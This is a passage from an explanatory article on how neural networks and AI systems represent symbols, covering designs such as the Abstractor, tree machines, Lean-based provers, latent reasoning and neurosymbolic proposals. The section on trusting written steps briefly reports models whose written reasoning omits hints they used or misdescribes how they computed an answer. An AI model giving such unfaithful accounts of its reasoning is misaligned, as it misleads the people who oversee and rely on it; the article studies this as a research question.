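wᵢ = softmax(z · vᵢ)

retrieved key = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …

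A controller, a small recurrent network, receives the retrieved key and a measure of how good the match was, but never z itself. It then writes a new key for the current item.

The sequence "iac ilege iac" follows the rule ABA. The first two items match nothing in memory, so the network stores them with the keys k₁ and k₂. The third item matches the first, so the controller receives k₁. The controller receives the same inputs in the same order for "ptest yi ptest", so whatever it learns from the first sequence must also apply to the second, as long as the network can tell which items are identical.

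*A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) reports that this network generalised perfectly to new items. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did much worse. A Neural Turing Machine, which has an external memory but stores everything together, did only slightly better than the LSTM. The Neural Turing Machine read its memory in the same way as this network, so the benefit probably came from separating variables from values, not just from having a memory.

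Standard transformers have to learn this separation, and in Li and Webb's experiments they did so only with a large vocabulary.

### Separating relations from objects

The Abstractor, a module for transformers, applies the same idea to attention. In ordinary self-attention, position i receives

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, V is a matrix, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight computed from the match between xᵢ and xⱼ. The Abstractor computes the weights in the same way but replaces the values:

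Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is a learned vector that, in the simplest version, stands only for position j. The only information the output contains about the objects is therefore how they are related. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) calls this restriction a relational bottleneck.

Suppose the third position in "iac ilege iac" divides its attention equally between the two matching items. The Abstractor then outputs ½s₁ + ½s₃, as it does for "ptest yi ptest". For any ABB sequence, it outputs ½s₂ + ½s₃. Ordinary attention would return the value for "iac" in the first sequence and for "ptest" in the second, so its outputs wouldn't show that the two sequences follow the same rule. The Abstractor has to copy an item's place instead of the item, while some heads in ordinary language models learn to do so.

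*Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) reports that the Abstractor learned from fewer examples on both purely relational tasks and more general sequence tasks.

The bottleneck also blocks information the network needs. From ½s₁ + ½s₃ alone, a network can determine that the next item should repeat the first, but not that the first is "ks", so it needs another route for the items themselves. Designers can provide one by combining the Abstractor with ordinary attention, but then information about the objects can reach later layers again.

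### Operating on whole trees

*Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos et al., 2023) introduces the Differentiable Tree Machine, which stores trees as TPRs and builds in three operations from the programming language Lisp. CAR extracts the left branch, CDR extracts the right, and CONS joins two trees. All three are fixed matrix operations, so they work on any tree. A transformer learns which operations to apply to which trees.

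To swap the branches of a tree T, the machine could compute CDR(T), then CAR(T), then CONS of the two results. But choosing one operation outright would be an abrupt step that is hard to train, so the machine uses a weighted mixture:

new tree = w₁ CAR(A) + w₂ CDR(B) + w₃ CONS(C, D)

The weights add up to 1, and A, B, C and D are themselves weighted sums of earlier trees. If one weight is 1 at every step, the machine runs an exact Lisp program. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it produces a blend of two trees, which a Lisp program never does.

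According to *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024), the machine runs for 12 to 28 steps, a number the designer sets in advance, and each step has its own transformer layer. The full TPRs also need room for every possible branch. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) presents a successor that stores only the occupied places in a tree. Each place has an address with one bit for each left or right turn. To extract a left branch, the successor keeps the addresses that begin with a left turn and removes their first bit.

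The successor needs far fewer parameters and much less memory, and can also handle ordinary sequences. It still fails to generalise on some tasks. The operations work on any tree, but the transformer that chooses them can make the same mistakes as any other transformer.

### Discrete codes

Codebook features, which Tamkin and colleagues proposed in 2023, make a network's activations discrete. The network compares each activation with a learned list of vectors, called the codebook, and passes on only the sum of the few most similar ones. This removes small errors in the activation, as Plate's clean-up memory does.

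A codebook provides stable units but no roles, so it doesn't by itself distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". It also greatly reduces how much information an activation can carry. Choosing 8 vectors from a list of 10,000 gives about 91 bits, while 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Picking the closest vectors also makes training harder because the choice is abrupt, so this step is commonly ignored when calculating how to adjust the weights.

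### Logic as matrix multiplication

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language for both neural networks and logic. It builds on the observation that applying a logical rule is essentially the same operation as multiplying arrays of numbers and adding up the results. Take the rule that x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y and y is a parent of z. Suppose Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cai's. In the matrix P, the rows stand for parents and the columns for children, in the order Ann, Bob, Cai:

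```
P = | 0  1  0 |      P × P = | 0  0  1 |
    | 0  0  1 |              | 0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0 |              | 0  0  0 |
```

The single 1 in P × P means that Ann is Cai's grandparent. If there were two routes between them, the entry would be 2, so a final step turns every positive number into 1.

You can also give each person a vector and store the facts as Ann ⊗ Bob + Bob ⊗ Cai. Multiplying this matrix by itself gives exactly Ann ⊗ Cai if the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. But if the vectors for Ann and Bob have a dot product of 0.3, the result also contains 0.3 × Ann ⊗ Bob, which wrongly represents Ann as partly a grandparent of her child Bob. Similar vectors help a network generalise, but here they also cause false conclusions, so the system has to keep such errors below the threshold for accepting a fact.

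*Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) tests both versions. The version with ordinary matrices gave the same results as a logic program. The version with learned vectors was tested on FB15k-237, a large collection of general facts. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.31 for missing facts and 0.33 for questions that required several steps. Always ranking the right answer third would score 0.33. The researchers acknowledge that other methods do better. *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues, 2026) uses related mathematics to combine logical formulas with probabilities.

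### Why the standard transformer is still standard

None of these designs has replaced the standard transformer in large language models, partly because they can be slow to train. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once because it already has the correct earlier tokens. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network has to process its items one at a time because each step depends on what the controller wrote before. Smolensky and colleagues would like future transformers to pass the whole final vector from one position to the next, as their compiled network does, but they note that this would complicate or even prevent the usual way of training. A text of 8,000 tokens would require 8,000 passes, one after another.

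The designers also have to choose the structure in advance. The tree machine is built on the assumption that binary trees suit the task, and Tracr requires the full vocabulary and the maximum length of the text. Such choices work well for Lisp programs and artificial puzzles, but less well for natural language. Smolensky and colleagues point out that decades of work on grammar rules never captured all of it.

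These designs also remove information that helps predict text. A good prediction of the word after "the dog chased the" depends on what dogs usually chase, and a module that only records which items match can't use that. A language model must also assign probabilities to many possible next words, but ALTA, for instance, can't express probabilities.

Standard transformers learn some symbol-like mechanisms without built-in structure when trained on enough varied data. Built-in structure therefore has its clearest advantage where data are scarce or where a rule must work for every symbol. It might still help large models, but the evidence comes mostly from small networks and artificial tasks, and the Abstractor paper leaves a more scalable version to future work.

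Smolensky and colleagues suggest a compromise in which only part of the residual stream holds symbols. Special attention heads would write to that part and clean up the result, while the rest of the model worked as usual and could read the symbols. They call this version "rather heavy-handed and naive" and report no experiments with it. To test the design fairly, researchers could train it and a standard transformer on the same text at several sizes, then check whether it handles new symbols better than the standard model without being worse at predicting ordinary text.

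## What changes when the symbols are kept outside the network?

An unmodified transformer can also write its symbols down as text, as language models already do when they write out intermediate steps. Each token stays unchanged in the text, so the model reads it back as the same embedding even a thousand steps later. This meets Newell and Simon's requirement that expressions last until some process explicitly changes them.

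When a model writes out its steps, only its memory moves outside the network, and the network still applies every rule. If the model writes a program, an interpreter applies the rules. If it writes a formal proof, a checker rejects any step that breaks the rules, but the network still has to find the steps.

### One multiplication, three ways

Take 347 × 68 = 23,596. To answer in a single pass, a network has to combine all these products internally:

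| Column | Products | With the carry | Digits in the answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 74 | 79 | 9 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Thousands | 3 × 6 = 18 | 23 | 23 | |

Llama 3 writes the answer from left to right, as "235" and then "96", but carries run from right to left, so it has to work out the carries before it writes anything. If its internal code for the tens column is slightly too high and it treats 79 as 80, the answer becomes 23,606 instead of 23,596.

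Networks can learn to combine the right digits when multiplying, but ordinary training seldom teaches them to. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a network that had learned this through implicit chain of thought, a training method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. Standard training didn't lead networks to the same solution. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that standard transformers almost always fail on numbers longer than those in their training data.

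That paper also points out that each step of school multiplication involves only two digits and a carry. A model that writes its working might produce:

```
7×8 = 56, write 6, carry 5
4×8 + 5 = 37, write 7, carry 3
3×8 + 3 = 27            so 347×8 = 2776
                        and 347×60 = 20820
2776 + 20820 = 23596
```

Once the model has written "37", small errors in its internal representation of 37 no longer matter. But it can still get a product wrong or copy 2776 as 2767. Small error rates also add up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers, for example, takes 400 single-digit products.

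With a code interpreter, the model writes `347 * 68`, the interpreter runs it, and the result comes back as text. Python multiplies whole numbers exactly, however long they are. The model can still write a wrong number into the program or misreport the output. Rounding can also still occur, because Python stores decimals with only about 16 significant digits. Converting 9,007,199,254,740,993 to that format changes the last digit to 2. The interpreter also doesn't check whether the program fits the question. If the model's program subtracts Oliver's five small kiwis, which should be counted, Python returns the wrong total, 185.

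### Geometry with a partner

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, divides the work between a language model and a deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry, and algebra for angles and lengths, until it can deduce nothing new. But many proofs need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The language model suggests one, and the engine tries again.

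Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and you want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. A poor suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof invalid, because every deduction comes from the engine.

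AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The engine alone solved 14, so the suggestions clearly helped.

### Searching for a proof in Lean

Few areas of mathematics outside geometry have an engine that can derive so much by itself. DeepMind's AlphaProof instead searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. You state a theorem and give commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what is left to prove. For example, to prove that n(n + 1) is always even, you could use a tactic that splits the goal into two cases, n even and n odd. The product is even in both cases because it has an even factor, n in the first and n + 1 in the second.

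AlphaProof's network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each resulting position is. Lean carries out the valid tactics and rejects the rest, and the search continues from the most promising positions. AlphaProof needs only one successful tactic for each goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into cases, it has to prove all of them. It then trains on the proofs it finds.

Training AlphaProof takes far more formal problems than people have written. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal problems. A mistranslation does little harm, because AlphaProof can still practise on the resulting problem. For a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on them before trying again.

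At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days.

A year later, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had recently argued that AI models increasingly depend on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. The olympiad result counts against the stronger claim that models need such tools for difficult mathematics. It doesn't show that they can do without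 external memory, since this model wrote out its reasoning for hours.

Lean systems kept improving too. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students. If a language model can find proofs without Lean, the main reason to use Lean is to check them. Former medallists graded OpenAI's five olympiad solutions, but human grading isn't practical for hundreds of research papers.

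### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

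The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

About 42% of the main results had Lean code. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about serious errors in the unformalised proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

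In August, OpenAI published ten results that its staff had helped to write up and formalise, and it took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. By contrast, it called the October manuscripts raw research data.

### What a checker guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the file adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", a keyword that marks a missing proof. You also have to trust the small program that checks the proof. Even so, Lean's acceptance is much stronger evidence than a referee's opinion.

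Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some natural number n smaller than 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0. The proof is correct, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will think the statement is false.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't include the paper's main claim. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a count from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. About 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main result, but readers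 can easily assume it does when a paper comes with Lean code.

A written proof may be wrong even when its main statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, but the original is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, so Lean verified the theorem but not the proof they had submitted.

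They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. At one point, the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is proved differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem may well be correct, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument have to check it themselves.

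Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. A person can still check a single translation, and the statement and definitions they need to check are usually far shorter than the proof.

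Interpreting symbols kept outside the network may still take expert judgment. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of physicists had reviewed the proof before the announcement. According to a critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, their assessment of the main result mostly checks that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The post also objects that OpenAI described related material as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction has no Higgs field. A proof checker could not settle that dispute, because it is about whether the formal object is the one physicists care about.

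### Guessing programs

A language model can also write programs as guesses and leave separate software to test them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs. The model suggests changes to promising ones, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best are added to the collection. This search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice.

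A similar method works on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, in which you infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and used the example pairs to select among them. This method solved about half of the puzzles in a public test set.

A program that passes the tests may still have the wrong rule. If the only example turns 2 into 4, the rule could be to add 2, double or square, which would turn 3 into 5, 6 or 9. Unlike a Lean proof, a test covers only the cases that somebody included. More examples and a preference for simple programs help, but neither guarantees the right rule.

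Some rules are also hard to express in code. In 2025, Jeremy Berman replaced the Python in his own ARC system with instructions in English, and his score rose. He had also switched to a newer model, so the change to English may not explain the improvement. No interpreter can run English instructions, so a language model had to follow them, which meant the rules were again applied inside the network.

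### Reasoning without words

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps a model's intermediate reasoning steps as vectors instead of writing them out as text. An ordinary model reduces its final vector to one token and takes that token as its next input, whereas Coconut feeds back the whole vector. The compiled network by Smolensky and colleagues also passes its final vector from one position to the next, but unlike Coconut, it cleans up the vector at every layer.

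*MIRAGE* (2026) describes how the model learns this in stages. Suppose a training example has three written steps and an answer. The model first learns to write the steps and the answer. Then a vector, called a continuous thought, replaces the first step, and the model predicts only the other two steps and the answer. In the end, three continuous thoughts have replaced all the steps, and only the answer remains as text.

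A continuous thought has room for thousands of bits, while a token from Llama 3's vocabulary conveys at most 17. Continuous thoughts also let the model avoid committing to one option too early. At a fork in a maze, a model that reasons in tokens has to write "left" or "right", but one vector could represent both options. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this as an implicit breadth-first search, which explores several paths side by side.

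The drawback of reasoning in continuous thoughts is that the model no longer removes noise by converting each step to a discrete symbol. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that noise accumulates from one continuous thought to the next. This matters little for a vague plan, but it can cause errors in a long multiplication, which needs exact digits.

Later designs stay closer to words. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Soft Thinking, which feeds back a mixture of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives the next digit a 60% chance of being 7 and a 40% chance of being 8, the next input is 0.6 × "7" + 0.4 × "8". This keeps both possibilities open, but the next step may have to multiply by something that isn't a digit. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains CODI, a 2025 method. It trains a model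 that doesn't write out its steps to match the internal states of one that does.

Readers can no longer follow the reasoning, since a continuous thought needn't correspond to any sentence. It's also unclear how much the models use these vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) proposes changing the vectors to see whether the answer changes, as it should if they hold the intermediate steps. *The Weight of Silence* argues that in a chess model the weights matter more than the latent scratchpad. If this is true of other models, some of the benefit of continuous thoughts may come from the extra training rather than from better memory.

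### Can you trust the written steps?

How much readers lose also depends on how accurately the written steps reflect what a model does internally. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one, although it had used two parallel paths. But Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, and steps that a model writes before answering could be more reliable.

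Written reasoning steps can also mislead. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A model can also write a correct step and then ignore it, as Claude 3.5 did in the river puzzle with the 300 kg boat.

You can test whether a model uses a written step by editing the step and letting the model continue. If you change 2776 to 2876 in the multiplication above, a model that relies on the text will answer 23,696. If it still answers 23,596, it has either corrected the error or computed the answer some other way. Lanham and colleagues ran experiments like this in 2023 and found that models' reliance on their written steps varied widely between tasks.

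Written steps are most likely to affect a model's answer when the problem is too long to solve in a single pass through the network. If a model can multiply two 20-digit numbers correctly only when it writes out the steps, it must be using the partial products. The steps may still omit why the model chose that method or whether a hint influenced it.

OpenAI published reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372 groups of results in the October manuscripts. That makes it hard to learn how the model found its proofs, but it doesn't make the Lean proofs less reliable, because Lean checks a proof the same way however the model found it.

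## How might a general AI represent symbols?

Proof checkers and code interpreters work on problems that someone has already stated precisely, but everyday instructions are looser. To follow "Ana lent Ben the key; if Ben loses it, tell Ana, not Carl," a system has to keep track of three people, a relation (the loan), a condition and an exclusion, perhaps for months. A second message might then read: "Ben has passed the key to Dana. If she loses it, tell Carl too." "She" almost certainly means Dana, but it could mean Ana. If Dana loses the key, the system should tell both Ana and Carl.

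Five proposals for a general AI would store this in quite different ways. The walk-throughs below follow from the designs and aren't test results.

### Symbols that emerge in a network

Some researchers expect a large network to develop the symbols it needs from its training data. McCoy and colleagues argue that symbolic structure must matter for intelligence, since even networks without built-in symbols learn it. In a talk, Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote the paper by Griffiths and colleagues, described networks as "a neural implementation of what is latently a symbolic system", but according to New Savanna's *Ellie Pavlick, (How) Does AI Think?* (2026), she later backed off from that statement in the same talk.

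In a transformer, each name has its own token position. If the mechanisms from simpler experiments carry over, tags connect Ana, Ben and the key, and the activations at later words also encode that Ana is the lender. The activation at "Carl" combines the name with the effect of "not". The word "if" changes the activations at all the words that follow it, so the condition has no position of its own.

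The second message adds new activations but can't change the earlier ones, so "tell Carl too" has to outweigh "not Carl" each time the model selects whom to tell. Once the conversation has dropped out of the model's context, the model needs either saved notes or a change to its weights to retain the updated instruction.

McCoy and colleagues also caution that symbols may emerge only because people used symbolic systems, such as language and code, to produce the training data. They add that language models receive far more words than any child hears, so learning from a human amount of data might require a built-in tendency towards symbols.

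### A network joined to explicit rules

Gary Marcus and Artur d'Avila Garcez favour neurosymbolic systems, which combine a trained network with explicit symbols and rules. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) reports Marcus's view that language models won't lead to AGI without symbolic techniques. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) more cautiously call the approach "likely necessary" for progress, but not sufficient.

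In such a system, the network might translate the first message into this:

```
lent(Ana, Ben, key)
loses(Ben, key) → tell(Ana)
loses(Ben, key) → not tell(Carl)
```

The people are names, the loan is a fact, the condition is the left side of each rule, and the exclusion has a line to itself. The second message adds three lines:

```
holds(Dana, key)
loses(Dana, key) → tell(Ana)
loses(Dana, key) → tell(Carl)
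```

With a variable, the single rule `loses(x, key) → tell(Ana)` would cover everyone who might hold the key. But the first message only mentioned Ben, and a logic engine can't determine whether the instruction was meant for everyone. The network has to determine that when it translates the message, just as it has to determine who "she" is. If the translation is wrong, the engine will correctly apply the wrong rule. And if the network had written the exclusion as plain `not tell(Carl)`, the second message would contradict it. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the system also needs a policy on which message takes precedence.

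d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, wants knowledge to pass in both directions. In his "neurosymbolic cycle", you extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them, put the results back into the network and train it further. For instance, a network might learn from pictures of block towers that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. As an explicit rule, this holds for any number of towers, and a system could reuse it to compare handwritten digits.

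He acknowledges that extraction is the main bottleneck and may be impossible for a network as large as a language model. He also proposes measuring an extracted rule's "fidelity", or how closely it matches the network. A rule with perfect fidelity could still be false, because the network may have learned something false. The logic guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the rule.

### A graph of knowledge and programs

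Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project is meant to make both knowledge and programs explicit and editable. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the project's central store, the Atomspace, as a metagraph, a network in which a link can join several nodes or other links. Ana, Ben and the key would be nodes, and one "lent" link would join all three. An "if" link would connect the link for Ben losing the key to the link for telling Ana. A second "if" link would lead to a "not" link applied to the link for telling Carl.

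So far this is much like the list of rules, but *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) explains that programs in MeTTa, the project's programming language, are themselves part of the graph, so they can rewrite one another as well as the facts. When the second message arrives, a program could find every rule about Ben and the key and copy it for Dana, with the new instruction about Carl.

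Goertzel's team hopes that a system like this could improve its own ways of thinking, but the same freedom makes mistakes more serious. A faulty program could delete both the exclusion and the program meant to check for such deletions.

### Predicting the world without words

Yann LeCun, who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks language is the wrong place to start. In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table. Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture, reports his argument that a system shouldn't act if it can't predict the consequences. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, summarizes the alternative as predicting the next state instead of the next token.

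A state here is an abstract description in numbers. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) "predict in representation space rather than pixel space", as Mila, a Canadian AI institute, puts it in its summary of a software library for them. To predict that a dropped cup will break, a system doesn't need to predict the shape of every piece. In a simple version,

next state = P(s, a)

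where s is the current state, a is a possible action and P is a trained network. The system tries out several actions in this way and picks the one whose predicted result has the lowest cost.

In the example, s would have to record who the people are and who has the key. When Ben loses the key, the system would compare the predicted results of telling Ana, telling Carl and telling nobody, so the condition wouldn't need a rule. The exclusion would be a high penalty for any state in which Carl knows. The second message would change the state so that Dana has the key, and would replace the penalty for telling Carl with a penalty for leaving him out.

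Predicting states instead of words doesn't remove the binding problem, because it provides no way for the vector s to distinguish "Ben has Ana's key" from "Ana has Ben's key". A video of Ana lending a key also looks the same as a video of her giving it away. AMI Labs aims to build systems that run physical equipment, where such social facts matter less.

A successful world model might contain symbols. The abstract of cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's *SSP Distinguished Speaker Lecture* at Stanford University (2026) describes all such models as "symbolic systems" in some sense, whether they are programs or are implicit in a network's weights.

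### Symbols that can be partly active

Smolensky rejects the division of labour that Marcus and d'Avila Garcez propose. He, McCoy and colleagues argue in *Neurocompositional computing* (2022) that separate neural and symbolic machines would work only if each kind of thinking were purely continuous or purely structured, whereas it is often both. For example, what a network learns about "lock" carries over to "fasten", but a symbol system can more easily build "lockable" from its parts and distinguish the two meanings of "unlockable" (impossible to lock, and possible to unlock).

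His alternative is gradient symbols. Tupper, Smolensky and Cho (2018), in *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*, describe them as symbols in structures whose activity can vary continuously. When the system reads "if she loses it", it could store

(0.8 Dana + 0.2 Ana) ⊗ loser

and so keep both readings open. The other people and the key would have roles too, and a further role would mark this whole clause as the condition. To update the code, the system would subtract one product and add another.

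The exclusion needs its own role, such as "don't tell". If the code for "don't tell Carl" were minus the code for "tell Carl", adding it to an earlier instruction to tell Carl would give zero, and the system would have no instruction about Carl.

Eventually the system has to act, and it can't tell Carl 80% of the news. It therefore needs a process that gradually forces each activity a towards 0 or 1, for example by adding the penalty

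q a²(1 − a)²

The penalty is zero when a is 0 or 1 and greatest when a is ½. As q grows, a blend of 0.8 Dana and 0.2 Ana moves towards 1 Dana and 0 Ana. Tupper and colleagues also found that the process reaches the best discrete answer only if it changes two settings over time in the right way.

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) takes a similar middle position about brains. He argues that the evidence rules out the classical language of thought but supports representations that share some of the structure of language without being digital. For artificial networks, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues suggest gradient symbols as a next step for their method. Their experiments on GPT-OSS used only whole symbols, so they don't test this idea.

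### How the designs compare

In the table, E means that experiments support the entry, at least on small tasks, and A means that it rests on argument.

| Design | Exactness | Learning from data | Link to the world | Changing a concept | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent symbols | Approximate (E) | Very good with enough data (E) | Through text, and images if it has them (A) | New text or retraining (A) | Partial, with special tools (E) |
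| Network plus rules | Exact after translation (E) | Harder, because rules are discrete (E) | Depends on the network (A) | Edit the rules, then retrain (A) | Good for the rules only (A) |
| Hyperon's graph | Exact if its programs are (A) | Programs rewrite each other (A) | Needs a link to perception (A) | Direct edits (A) | Good while the graph is small (A) |
| World model | Unclear for instructions (A) | From video and other sensors (E) | Direct for visible things (A) | Retraining (A) | Poor without special tools (A) |
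| Gradient symbols | Exact once settled (A) | Good on a small copying task (E) | Depends on the network (A) | Similar concepts change together (A) | Good if the roles are known (A) |

In a copying task from Smolensky and colleagues, networks had to repeat five digits, but the training data never contained a digit n in position n, such as a 4 in fourth place. Networks with more built-in role structure handled these missing combinations better. The task is a fair test of one property on a tiny problem, but it provides little evidence about a general AI.

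The E entries also come from different tasks, so you can't use them to rank the designs. To compare them fairly, you would give every design the same messages about keys and loans and the same amount of training data.

### Exact rules are hard to learn

A rule that is either kept or broken is another abrupt step, so it provides no training signal. Suppose a network assigns a 90% probability to Ben having lost the key, but would tell Ana so with a probability t of only 0.2.

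*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes two remedies, which are to make the rule itself continuous or to work with probabilities. With the second, and treating the two events as independent, the chance of breaking the rule is

0.9 × (1 − t)

This starts at 0.72 and falls by 0.009 each time t rises by 0.01, so training can now improve t. But the result is a strong tendency to tell Ana, not a rule. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network may not obey such constraints after training.

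According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. In the same article, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake". LeCun's word is too strong, because AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had accepted without needing gradients through Lean. Sutton's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns whether hand-built parts will still be worth having as networks improve. Better performance by unaided networks would support him, but it wouldn't guarantee that a particular rule will hold.

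### What connects a symbol to the world?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only more unfamiliar symbols in each definition. The rule `loses(Ben, key) → tell(Ana)` has the same problem, because the engine would run just as before if you replaced each name with a random string.

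Harnad suggested connecting the most basic symbols to the world through perception, possibly using neural networks to learn the categories. Other symbols could then get their meaning from these basic ones. For example, if you can recognise horses and stripes, and somebody has told you that a zebra is a striped horse, you can recognise a zebra the first time you see one.

Neurosymbolic systems and Hyperon both need something like this, and in neurosymbolic systems, the network can supply it. But the network might connect a name to the wrong thing. Belle and Marcus mention evidence that networks can learn properties other than the ones their designers intended. For example, a component labelled `loses` might respond to Ben searching his pockets instead.

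World models have the most direct connection, since they learn from video and other sensor data, but not every relation is visible. d'Avila Garcez points out that a picture of two towers shows which is taller, but a picture of a 3 and a 7 doesn't show which is greater. "Lent" is like the digits, because its meaning lies in the expectation that Ben will return the key, and text contains plenty of evidence about such expectations. So a system trained only on text may represent "lent" rather well and "key" rather badly, and a system trained only on video may do the reverse.

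### Changing a concept

Passing the key to Dana changes a fact, but if the lock is electronic and the "key" is a code on Ben's phone, the system has to revise what "lose" means. Ben can lose the code by forgetting it, but Ana is probably more worried that someone else will learn it, and in that case Ben still has it.

In a set of rules, someone has to notice that `loses` no longer fits and write a new definition. The new definition then applies to every rule that uses `loses`, including rules about gloves and umbrellas, where the old one was fine. d'Avila Garcez expects learning to revise rules that the data contradict, but here the data may not contradict the rule until a stranger opens the door. Hyperon could use programs to look for definitions that no longer work, though someone or something has to write those programs.

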